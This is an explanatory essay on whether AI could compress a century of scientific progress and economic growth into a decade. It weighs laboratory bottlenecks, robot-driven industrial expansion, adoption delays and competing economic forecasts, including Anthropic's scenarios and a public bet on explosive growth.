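Most of the difference between the columns comes from hands-on work, which takes up 38 to 41 per cent of working time in chemistry, materials science, biomedicine and agriculture, but only about 4 per cent in most other fields. The limit of 16 in computational fields comes from price instead. Anthropic assumes that an hour of a researcher's time costs $95 and that AI does the same work for $6, so a fixed research budget buys about 16 times as much. If AI cost half as much, the limit would double to 32.

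The laboratory figure would rise much less. An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between thinking and hands-on work roughly reproduces Anthropic's figure of 3 to 4 times, and at that elasticity, laboratory research would increase only about sixfold even if AI were free. Progress would speed up less than research increases, because researchers duplicate each other's work. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's allowance for this duplication, 16 times the research makes progress 8 times as fast, and 3.5 times the research makes it 2.6 times as fast, before ideas get any harder to find.

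All three companies sell AI to scientists and benefit if people believe it speeds up science, but they also published findings that don't help sales, such as the backlog and the low ceiling for laboratories. The larger problem may be that the studies measured messages, hours and opinions rather than discoveries. Anthropic's sorting model also put only 69 per cent of test sessions under the right task, though its results for whole fields are more reliable.

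### Fast fields, simulations and robots

Since MacAskill and Moorhouse judge progress by the average across fields, slow drug trials don't refute their claim. Suppose half of all research is in computational fields and half in laboratory fields, and AI does all the non-physical work. Anthropic's figures then imply that progress would be 8 times as fast in computational fields and 2.6 times as fast in laboratory fields, an average of about 5. If AI became ten times cheaper, the average would rise to about 24, well above the tenfold speedup the claim requires, but laboratory fields would still progress only about 3 times as fast as they do now.

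So the average could reach a century while chemistry and medicine advanced by about thirty years. Whether that counts as a century of technological progress depends on how well progress in one field substitutes for progress in another. A better battery needs new materials, and chemists would still have to test them however many theorems mathematicians proved. Fast fields do help slow ones, as Aaronson expects of mathematics, but mostly by supplying ideas, and laboratories already have a backlog of ideas to test.

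Simulation would help laboratories directly. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, can often replace months of laboratory work with a few minutes of computing. But it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. Biologists have no comparable data for whole cells. More than a hundred scientists are trying to build a "virtual cell", a simulation accurate enough to experiment on, and Asimov Press argues that they will first need far more data from real cells. Most methods measure one kind of molecule at one moment, but a simulation has to predict how thousands of kinds change together. A good virtual cell could still speed up biology enormously, but if it takes five years of experiments to build, it will help only in the second half of the decade.

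Better-chosen experiments could save time from the first day. Suppose one of 1,000 genes causes a defect. Testing them one by one takes up to 1,000 experiments. A biologist could instead give each gene a different ten-digit binary number and run ten experiments at once. The first switches off every gene whose first digit is 1, the second every gene whose second digit is 1, and so on. The defect disappears only in the experiments that switch off the gene causing it, so the results reveal that gene's number. In a real cell, though, switching off 500 genes would probably kill it, and backups like those for Akt1 would confuse the results. How many experiments a better design can save depends on how orderly the thing under study is, which biologists don't know in advance.

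If robots were cheap and good enough, they could take over the hands-on 40 per cent and remove the ceiling in Anthropic's scenarios. They could also work 168 hours a week. Asimov Press doubts that this will happen soon, because even common experiments often give different results when repeated, and finding out why takes a person who notices odd things. Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, describes a project at his laboratory that kept failing for six months because a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket. A robot would have to see the oily film on the dish and know that it didn't belong there. Rodriques's example is about today's robots, and AI that could do all of a scientist's thinking would presumably be better at spotting the film, if it had a camera and could lift the dish.

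Even perfect robots would have to wait for cells to grow. Human cells that divide once a day take about 20 days to get from one cell to a million, so a laboratory that never paused could run 18 such rounds a year. If a laboratory now takes three months to plan, run and analyse each round, it completes four a year, so automation would make it about four and a half times as fast. It could then run about 180 rounds in a decade, enough to learn a great deal about cells, but only three three-year trials in patients could be run one after another in the same time.

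## Growth when machines replace labour in production

Robots that could run a laboratory could also run a factory. An economy that manufactured robot workers might achieve a century's growth in output in ten years without any new discoveries, by making more of what people already know how to make.

### What limits machines now

In the textbook model of growth, a country saves part of its output and spends it on machines and other capital. The extra machines pile up against a workforce that hardly grows. If capital earns a third of all income, doubling it raises output by only 26 per cent, because the same people have to run twice as many machines. Each year the capital stock grows by

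saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

If an economy saves 25 per cent of its output, has three dollars of capital for every dollar of yearly output, and loses 5 per cent of its capital to wear each year (depreciation), its capital grows by about 3 per cent a year. By the time capital has doubled, with no more workers and no better technology, output per unit of capital has fallen from one third to 0.21. Nearly all saving then goes into replacing worn-out machines, and growth has almost stopped.

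If machines can do the workers' tasks, doubling capital doubles output. Output per unit of capital stays at one third, and growth of 3 per cent a year can continue for as long as there are raw materials and space. The world economy already grows at about that rate, so replacing labour keeps growth from slowing but does not speed it up unless capital also becomes more productive. If output per unit of capital rose to 1, the same formula would give growth of 20 per cent a year, and explosive growth of 30 per cent would require a rise to 1.4.

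Capital could become that productive if the machines that replace workers are cheap. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour. It does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Output per dollar of capital would be much lower across a whole economy, because robots also need factories, mines and power stations, which produce far less per dollar.

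### Three arguments for explosive growth

In the most systematic review of this route, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three arguments that AI able to replace workers would cause explosive growth.

One argument is that production and research would feed each other. Suppose that doubling everything investment can add to, including AI workers, gives d doublings of output, and that doubling cumulative research gives r doublings of technology. Growth then accelerates if

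d + r > 1

For technology as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu use an r of 0.32, taken from Bloom and colleagues' data. Economists usually take d to be 1, since doubling the number of factories and workers should double output. That makes r + d equal to 1.32, and growth would still accelerate as long as d stayed above 0.68. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for AI software improving itself, where r alone has to exceed 1.

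An economy can meet this condition and still take decades to reach explosive growth. If it starts with the figures above, and cumulative research doubles whenever capital does, output growth takes about 45 years to reach 30 per cent. For growth to reach that rate within a decade, capital would have to be much more productive from the start, or research would have to speed up on its own.

Erdil and Besiroglu's argument from cheap AI workers leaves new technology out altogether. They calculate that growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if an AI worker costs less than

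$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

They estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain would cost about $15,000, so a saving rate of 20 per cent would be enough. Because they treat depreciation as negligible, output per unit of capital in the earlier formula would be 1.5.

The $15,000 estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing power, which is within the range of expert estimates, people would have to save everything they produced. The estimate also leaves out robot bodies. A $30,000 robot for every AI worker would triple the cost and raise the required saving rate to 43 per cent. But Erdil and Besiroglu note that the price of computing was halving every two and a half years, a rate at which it would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

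Erdil and Besiroglu's remaining argument is that rapid automation could cause a burst of growth even if some tasks stayed human. If AI does 90 per cent of tasks in unlimited amounts, all workers can move to the other tenth. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output then rises 100-fold, so growth would average more than 30 per cent a year if the change took less than about 17 years. They consider this argument weaker than the other two. The result depends heavily on AI labour being unlimited, and they estimate that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

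### The objections and their odds

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections. They judge five of them, including regulation and errors in official statistics, "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. They judge the other four, including a preference for goods and services provided by people, "very unlikely" to prevent it.

One of the more serious objections is that automation could be slow. If full automation raised output 10,000-fold but took 80 years, growth would average only about 12 per cent a year, compared with 30 per cent if it took 35 years. Erdil and Besiroglu think it would take at most about 30 to 40 years. They also point out that most of the growth would come at the end, because the last tasks to be automated limit output until then.

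AI might also be too unreliable to work without supervision. If people still had to do a quarter of all tasks, and the elasticity were a third, output would rise only eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could prevent explosive growth, but regard both assumptions as pessimistic.

Inputs that nobody can manufacture, such as land, could also limit growth. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the beginning of farming, and one new obstacle has appeared in that time, when population stopped keeping up with output. From this record alone, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a 40 per cent chance that another obstacle appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They lower the figure after looking at specific resources, because people use little of the available land and sunlight.

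Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly everything people do, and that any estimate below 20 per cent is unreasonably low. Even if each of the nine objections probably fails, several small risks can add up. If five independent objections each had a 15 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them fail would be only 44 per cent. They argue that the objections aren't independent, since AI clever enough to get round one obstacle would probably get round others, and this makes the combined risk smaller. Their forecast also runs to 2100, so it allows for growth that becomes explosive decades after AI reaches parity, which would be too late for a compressed century as MacAskill and Moorhouse define it.

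### A simulation of the whole loop

Arguments like these leave out how much people would choose to invest in AI. *GATE* (2025) describes a simulation of the world economy, built by Epoch AI, that includes this choice. In the simulation, spending on chips and research increases the computing power available for AI, adjusted for better algorithms. That computing power determines which tasks AI can do and how many AI workers are available for each. AI workers, people and machines produce the world's output, and part of that output pays for more chips and research.

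In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the simulation may exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks, and exceeds 30 per cent a year once AI can do 50 to 70 per cent of them. They had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back much more.

The simulation's assumptions explain much of this. It assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, and that people whose work AI takes over move into other tasks immediately. Unlimited AI labour for 30 per cent of tasks then raises output by about 80 per cent, before anyone builds more ordinary machines. That gain alone amounts to growth of 22 per cent a year if AI takes over the tasks in three years, or 4 per cent a year if it takes fifteen. The gain falls to 39 per cent with an elasticity of 0.3, the value behind Jones and Tonetti's slower forecasts.

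The result depends heavily on the pace of automation, which is extremely fast in the simulation because the world invests enormous sums. An imaginary planner who knows how AI will develop decides how much to spend. For 2025 the planner chooses $25 trillion, almost a quarter of world output, compared with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. The simulated economy then grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely.

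Potlogea and Ho also ran the simulation with more frictions. Investors could not be sure that AI would ever do more than 30 per cent of tasks, developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, and workers could not change tasks. Growth still reached 12 per cent a year when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, and became explosive around full automation. In a separate run that let workers change tasks but kept the other two frictions, the planner still invested about 15 per cent of world output in AI in the first year, far more than the world actually invested. Potlogea and Ho don't know why the gap is so large, but suggest that the world may be investing too little and that investors may see problems the simulation leaves out.

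Some omissions make the simulation's growth estimates too low. For example, it assumes that technology outside AI never improves, so a cure for a disease or a better battery adds nothing to output. Other omissions make the estimates too high. The most important one for the production route is that the simulation doesn't distinguish physical tasks from mental ones. By default, it also has no limit on land or natural resources.

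### Robots that build robots

Physical work needs robots as well as computing power, and robots could build more robots and the factories that make them. Researchers at Forethought call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, so that people can do skilled jobs with little training. Next, robots replace the workers, and factories can reproduce themselves. Finally, machines assemble products atom by atom.

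Forethought's 2025 essay *The industrial explosion* argues that this process starts later than the acceleration in AI software and moves more slowly. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, while the efficiency of robots may take one to four years to double. Each round also takes longer, because factories have to build new robots before those robots can help.

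Estimates of how fast the robot population could double range from about a year down to a week. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that income from robots could fund enough new ones to double their number within months, or sooner with outside investment. As evidence that much shorter doubling times are physically possible, they cite fruit flies and duckweed, a floating plant that can double its weight in less than 48 hours. In a podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case that industry could double every week.

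Duckweed can double much more easily than an industrial economy, though, because it needs only light, water and dissolved nutrients to copy itself. Robots need mines, power stations and chip factories, all of which have to double too. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people and robots, unlike plants, can put off growing to build something that helps them grow faster later. That may be true in the long run, but no one has designed a factory that works anything like duckweed, so doublings in weeks are too speculative to support a forecast for the first decade.

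### How fast present-day factories could copy themselves

The estimate of about a year has better evidence. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder used official American tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. He calculated how fast the economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work and every industry kept its present methods. He sets the saving rate in the opening formula at 100 per cent and lets the economy specialise in whatever makes it grow. Machinery rises from 1 to 17 per cent of output, and construction from 5 to almost 20 per cent. He then adds obstacles one at a time.

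| What the calculation includes | Doubling time at today's working hours | Doubling time if plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| + the cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| + more expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| + time to build and install | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| + people consume about half of output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

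The last row corresponds to growth of about 26 and 38 per cent a year. The cost of robots makes little difference, but consumption matters far more, because the other rows assume that people consume nothing. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to avoid falling behind their rivals.

These speeds assume an economy already built for growth, which doesn't exist yet. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few machine tools. In the section of *The AI Industrial Explosion* on the transition, Binder measures the size of the economy by its energy production, because everything needs energy and energy production is slow to expand. If half of output goes into investment and new capital takes half a year to come into use, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later.

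If output then doubled every 20 months, Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half its output, it would be about 16 times as high after ten years. A century of growth at 3 per cent a year would multiply world output by 19. The production route could therefore come close to a century of growth in physical output within a decade. It would involve almost no technological progress, however, because apart from the AI and robots, every factory would still use the methods of 2017.

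The ten years also have to start when machines can do both physical and mental work. If good enough robots arrived two years after AI reached parity in research, energy production would grow by a factor of about 7 by the end of the decade instead of 16. Binder thinks the gap would be short, because AI that can do every remote job should be able to control a robot. People have done skilled work, including surgery, through remote-controlled machines for decades, so he argues that the hardware is mostly good enough already.

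### Energy, materials and land

Oil would run short first. According to Binder, building enough capital to make the economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Coal would last much longer but would do enormous damage to the climate. He calculates that switching the economy entirely to electricity would raise its fastest doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.5 with solar power or 1.4 with nuclear. The solar figure is too optimistic because it allows for only four hours of battery storage. Binder acknowledged in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that this is not enough.

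Metals matter less. Mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two or three times as much equipment after several doublings, but mining is such a small part of the economy that growth would hardly slow.

There would be enough land and sunlight for growth to continue through the decade. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, towns and other built-up areas cover 1.5 per cent of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. Even if people used land and sunlight no more efficiently than they do now, output could grow about 67-fold before land ran out. If output doubled every 20 months, that would take ten years.

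Particular parts may be a bigger problem than raw materials. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that factories can make enough high-precision gears for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That is 30 times as many humanoids as manufacturers were producing, but the economy in Binder's model has more than 20 million robots after four years. Production of all kinds of robots has been doubling about every three years. Suppliers could build new gear factories, and many of the robots in an automated factory wouldn't need to look human, but these figures still seem like a reason to expect slower growth in the first few years than in Binder's model.

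Advanced chips could be another bottleneck, though readers disagreed with Binder about this. He replied that chips are a small share of the capital a robot economy needs, so it could afford to spend much more on them. One reader thought money might not be enough, because chip production is so complex and new equipment takes so long to arrive. Input-output tables can't settle this, because they record how much an industry spends on equipment, not whether spending ten times as much would bring ten times the equipment within a year.

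### Broad automation or research first?

Researchers disagree about how much of AI's effect would come through production rather than research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that production will matter more. Output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute about a fifth of this growth (0.4 points) to research and development and about half to more capital per worker. American employers spend 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so Erdil and Barnett expect AI companies to earn far more by automating ordinary work than by automating research.

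The one-fifth figure probably understates the importance of research, because it leaves out of research's share the extra machines that better technology makes worthwhile. By Erdil and Barnett's own figures, research accounts for half of TFP growth. But this objection is much weaker once machines can replace workers, because more capital then raises output even if technology doesn't improve.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that research will be one of the last jobs AI can fully take over. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks is among those six. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They expect AI to have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs by the time it can do all of that, so the public would see the change coming long before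 science sped up.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, accepts that broad automation might add more to growth but expects AI research to be automated first. AI researchers are expensive to employ, so replacing them is worthwhile even while AI is costly to run. Their work also tolerates mistakes, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be right nearly every time. AI companies know the job well, have their own records to train models on, and face few regulations. The reply adds that automating a few fields, such as chip design and weapons, could change the balance of power between countries well before it had a visible effect on economic growth.

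The amount of research work AI agents already do at OpenAI suggests that the reply has been right about the order so far. But Erdil and Barnett's claim is about research as a whole, and people still choose the problems and do the laboratory work.

Which route matters more also depends on whether the aim is technological progress or growth in output. A century of technological progress requires research, however many factories there are, while a century of output growth could come mostly from production. The production route could still help research a great deal by supplying its equipment. At an elasticity of 0.5 between thinking and physical inputs, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires laboratories to expand by 63 to 90 per cent a year. Binder's automated economy grows by about 80 per cent a year if it reinvests everything, and laboratories, as a small part of the economy,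 could grow faster than the rest.

Growth in output could also speed up AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop that can operate even if AI does no research. More capable AI raises output, the extra output pays for more computing power and data, and these make AI more capable. The paper lists how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other one and combines the effects into a single number, the dominant eigenvalue. If this number is above 1, progress accelerates, even if better algorithms alone would not be enough to sustain it. The loop adds the rest of the economy to the earlier example, in which weak loops in software and chips accelerated together. Like the loop in chips, it would be delayed by construction.

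## From discovery to measured growth: adoption, demand and forecasts

New technology raises income only if firms use it and somebody buys what they make with it. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argue that forecasts of very fast growth underestimate how hard this is. They accept that AI's capabilities are exploding and will continue to. But they consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline.

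### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas have no quarrel with growth theory. They show that a slightly extended textbook model can produce an explosion once machines replace workers. Their doubts are about practice, where they think five assumptions must all hold:

1. Firms automate work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what firms have automated, and not on messy jobs, personal services or scarce materials.
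3. Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself grows explosively.

They also advise people to guess how much richer a country will be in 15 years before guessing its growth rate. Doubling in that time sounds like a lot but takes growth of only 4.7 per cent a year, while a tenfold increase takes 16.6 per cent. This is a useful check, though intuitions about levels can be wrong too. Few people in 1960 would have guessed that Japan would be nearly three times as rich by 1975.

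### Why firms take so long to change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of an AI method from the later steps of building products with it, getting people to try them, and spreading them through the economy. In their view, only invention moves at the speed of AI research, because the later steps depend on how fast people learn and how fast organisations, laws and habits change.

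Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity, which took about forty years to have much effect on productivity. Factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need similar reorganisation. They also think that hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous will have to learn from cautious use in the real world, as makers of driverless cars did.

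Widespread use of AI doesn't mean that people do much of their work with it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. More recent figures show the same gap. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, reports that 18 per cent of American firms used AI in late 2025, or 32 per cent when larger firms are given more weight. It puts AI's share of the work it affects at about a tenth in mid-2026. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports that most companies are still experimenting with AI or running pilots, and only about a third have begun to use it at scale.

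Reorganising can also lower measured productivity at first. If a firm takes a tenth of its staff off their usual work for a year to redesign how it operates, output per worker falls by about a tenth, and the benefit comes later. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (赵, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, thinks many companies are at the bottom of the curve. He said large firms keep their data in separate systems, and that a capable model achieves little until someone gives it the right information.

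Regulation adds to the delay. An International Monetary Fund (IMF) study, summarised in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), estimated that rules on occupations, AI safety and privacy could reduce Europe's productivity gains from AI by over 30 per cent, assuming the rules halve AI's reach in the work they cover.

A simple calculation shows how much delay matters to a compressed century. Suppose that discoveries speed up tenfold at parity, and that each takes L years on average to come into use, some much less and some much more. The number of years of ordinary progress that firms put to use in the first decade is then

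100 − 9 × L × (1 − e^(−10/L))

| Average delay before use | Years of ordinary progress in use after ten years |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 82 |
| 5 years | 61 |
| 10 years | 43 |
| 20 years | 29 |

With a ten-year delay in adoption, a century's worth of discoveries made in a decade could produce less than half a century's worth of growth in total factor productivity (TFP) in that decade. The rest of the growth would come in the following years, as firms adopted the remaining discoveries.

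AI could also shorten the delay. It can rewrite old software, train staff and plan a reorganisation, none of which an electric motor could do. New firms could also build themselves around AI and take customers from slower rivals. OpenAI's research organisation changed how it works within a few months, though its staff are unusually willing and AI does their kind of work well. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports a related argument from Imas and co-authors. AI that is good at single tasks may change wages and prices only gradually, but AI agents that coordinate well enough to run large parts of a firm could change employment and market concentration abruptly. AI's potential to speed its own adoption is the best reason to doubt that adoption will take as long as it did with electricity. This potential is much smaller in hospitals and power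 grids, where the delay comes from testing and permission.

### Spending moves to whatever stays expensive

Even quick adoption raises growth less and less if Baumol's cost disease moves spending away from what AI improves. Suppose, for example, that 40 per cent of a country's workers are farmers, as in the United States around 1900, and a new method doubles what each of them produces. People don't eat twice as much, so half the farmers can leave for other jobs. The country then produces as much food as before and a third more of everything else, so total output rises by 20 per cent.

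If the same doubling happened when farming was 1 per cent of the economy, it would free only half a per cent of the workforce and raise output by half a per cent. If American farmers became a hundred times as productive tomorrow, the country would be only about 1 per cent richer.

AI could do to office work what tractors did to farming, but much faster. Suppose half of all spending goes on work that AI makes 30 per cent more productive each year, and the other half goes on work such as nursing and building repairs, where productivity grows by 1 per cent a year. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5.

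| Years since the start | Share of spending on the fast half | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15% a year |
| 10 | 22% | 7% a year |
| 20 | 7% | 3% a year |

After ten years, the fast half is 14 times as productive as at the start, but the whole economy produces only 2.7 times as much, which is still far more growth than rich countries usually have in a decade. In this example, Moll and Imas would be wrong about the first few years and right about the long run.

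Baumol's disease slows growth only while productivity in some important sector grows slowly. If robots can do nursing and repairs, spending moves to the work that hasn't been automated. People may want a person to do some of that work, such as teaching small children or leading a funeral, however good machines become. Nobody knows how much of their income people would spend on such services if everything else were nearly free.

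### Buyers, attacks and missing gains

Moll and Imas's third assumption matters most if AI's gains go to a small group. In the most extreme of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, GDP is almost a third higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, but workers' total income is practically unchanged because the extra income goes to owners of capital. If those owners neither spent nor invested it, firms would have no reason to produce so much. Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out this possibility, since it doesn't allow job losses to reduce demand. However, owners who invest their profits in more data centres and robots create a great deal of demand, so the main danger is that they lose confidence and stop investing.

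Cyberattacks would have to be enormous and keep getting worse to have much effect on the growth rate. They would have to destroy an additional 4 per cent of output every year to cut annual growth from 15 per cent to 10 per cent. A single disaster would erase a year or two of growth.

Official statistics would also miss part of any gain. They count very little of what AI does for people at home. If someone asks a chatbot for advice instead of paying a lawyer $200, GDP falls by $200 even if the advice is just as good. Business use is also hard to measure. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that companies often record the cost of training models and preparing data as a running expense, even though it is an investment. GDP can then overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it includes the huge spending on equipment, and understate the later productivity benefits.

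Spending on AI equipment is already large enough to affect growth. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) links to a report that AI-related investment added 1.39 percentage points to American growth over the four quarters to September 2026. But investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so if companies spent the same amount again next year, it would add nothing. EconoTimes reports that the economist Jason Furman thinks the building boom and higher share prices have clearly supported demand. He also sees early signs that AI has made the economy slightly more productive, but calls that evidence debatable.

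### One formula, two answers

Two of the best-known forecasts come from the same formula and differ tenfold. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs that Daron Acemoglu and then Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel chose in 2024. The formula multiplies four numbers:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × cost saving on each × labour's share of costs

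| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs in exposed work | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Extra TFP growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply. Acemoglu thought even his figure might be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. When he allowed for harder tasks, his estimate of the ten-year gain fell below 0.53 per cent.

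Both are early estimates, and by 2026 some of their inputs were out of date, especially Acemoglu's. His 20 per cent came from ratings of what the language models of 2023 could help with. By late 2025, people were already making significant use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in tasks that made up about 14 per cent of all work. Korinek and colleagues get this figure by giving half weight to tasks in which AI only assists. The 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for its own system. A general-purpose model can do many tasks without that expense, and the price of running one has fallen several-fold each year.

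Acemoglu's estimate of the cost saving has held up better. Korinek and colleagues base the gain in their modest scenario on trials of AI at work, and it amounts to a saving of about 26 per cent, almost the same as his. Conversations with Claude suggest that people finish tasks about five times as fast with it, but the conversations don't show how long people spend checking the results afterwards.

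With Korinek and colleagues' inputs for mid-2026, the formula implies that AI has already raised TFP by 0.25 to 0.4 per cent. That is roughly half of what Acemoglu expected by 2034, and too little to notice in the national statistics.

Neither forecast tests the claim about a compressed century. The formula covers savings on work that people already do but has no term for new products or discoveries. It is also an approximation for small changes, so it would be unreliable for an AI that took over most jobs.

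### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues use a more detailed model in the same tradition to describe the American economy up to 2030. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject. Anton Korinek is its head of transformative AI economic studies, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). McCrory is a co-author, and some of the inputs come from Anthropic's data. Korinek and colleagues write that the views are their own, and they don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

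| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
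| Growth of GDP | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Growth of TFP | – | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario differs from the others in both capability and adoption. It requires the share of work done with AI to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years. On the path that Korinek and colleagues assume, by mid-2029 firms would use AI for half the work it affects. On the modest path, they would reach half around the end of 2035.

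Adoption alone makes a large difference. In the simple four-part formula, keeping the extreme scenario's capabilities but using the modest scenario's adoption cuts the TFP gain by 2030 from 14.4 to 4.8 per cent. Korinek told Michigan Public that amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it. Jack Clark of Anthropic expects AI to become extremely good but "make its way into the economy more slowly".

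Hardly any of the growth in these scenarios comes from research. The stock of ideas in the model grows by 1.67 per cent a year without AI and by 2.02 per cent in the extreme scenario. Physical tasks hold research back, and four years is too short for extra research to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate a likely lower bound because they leave out some of the ways in which research and automation speed each other up. They also leave out rapid progress in robots.

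The extreme scenario therefore describes a burst of automation. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of gain to that from the light bulb. Productivity rose while people were installing light bulbs, then levelled off at a higher level. They contrast the light bulb with the dynamo, which led to many further inventions, and the microscope, which helped scientists discover things. Compressing a century of technological progress into a decade would require AI to aid discovery as the microscope did. It would also require TFP to grow by 13 per cent a year, compared with 7.3 per cent even in the extreme scenario.

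Eighteen economists who weren't authors, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on a draft of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which lists criticisms it hasn't yet addressed. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was only a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates what the data already show. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

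### The bet, and replies to Moll and Imas

Moll has bet money on slow growth, though Imas isn't a party to the signed terms. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the August 2026 agreement, in which Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from Will MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American GDP per head rises within a year to at least 15 per cent above its previous peak. A rebound from a recession doesn't count, because growth is measured from the peak, and the terms exclude AI systems from the population.

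At odds of four to one, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such a year is 20 per cent, so he presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll thinks it is lower. The bet is an imperfect test of their views. Moll would win if growth reached only 12 per cent, even though that would refute what he and Imas wrote. A single year at 15 per cent would be enough for MacAskill to win, though a compressed century would take ten years at 22 per cent. And if AI reaches parity in 2032, the bet will probably end before anyone knows which view is right. Other people had apparently joined by November, since EconoTimes names the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's, with different stakes.

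The extreme scenario would win the bet for MacAskill. Korinek and colleagues measure growth in logarithms, and their 15.4 per cent is 16.6 per cent in ordinary terms, or about 16 per cent per head. The scenario also suggests that Moll and Imas are wrong to say all five assumptions must hold. In it, people still do 70 per cent of the work without AI, and research barely speeds up. The GATE simulation also reached very fast growth without any progress in technology outside AI. Research has to accelerate only if double-digit growth is to last. Moll and Imas could fairly answer that without the fifth assumption, the case for fast growth depends more on the first, because automation would have to be extremely fast.

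The chance that all five assumptions hold also depends on whether they are independent. If they were, and each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold 17 per cent of the time. But AI that could automate research would probably also help firms adopt it, so the chance of all five holding would be higher. Erdil and Besiroglu made the same point about their nine objections.

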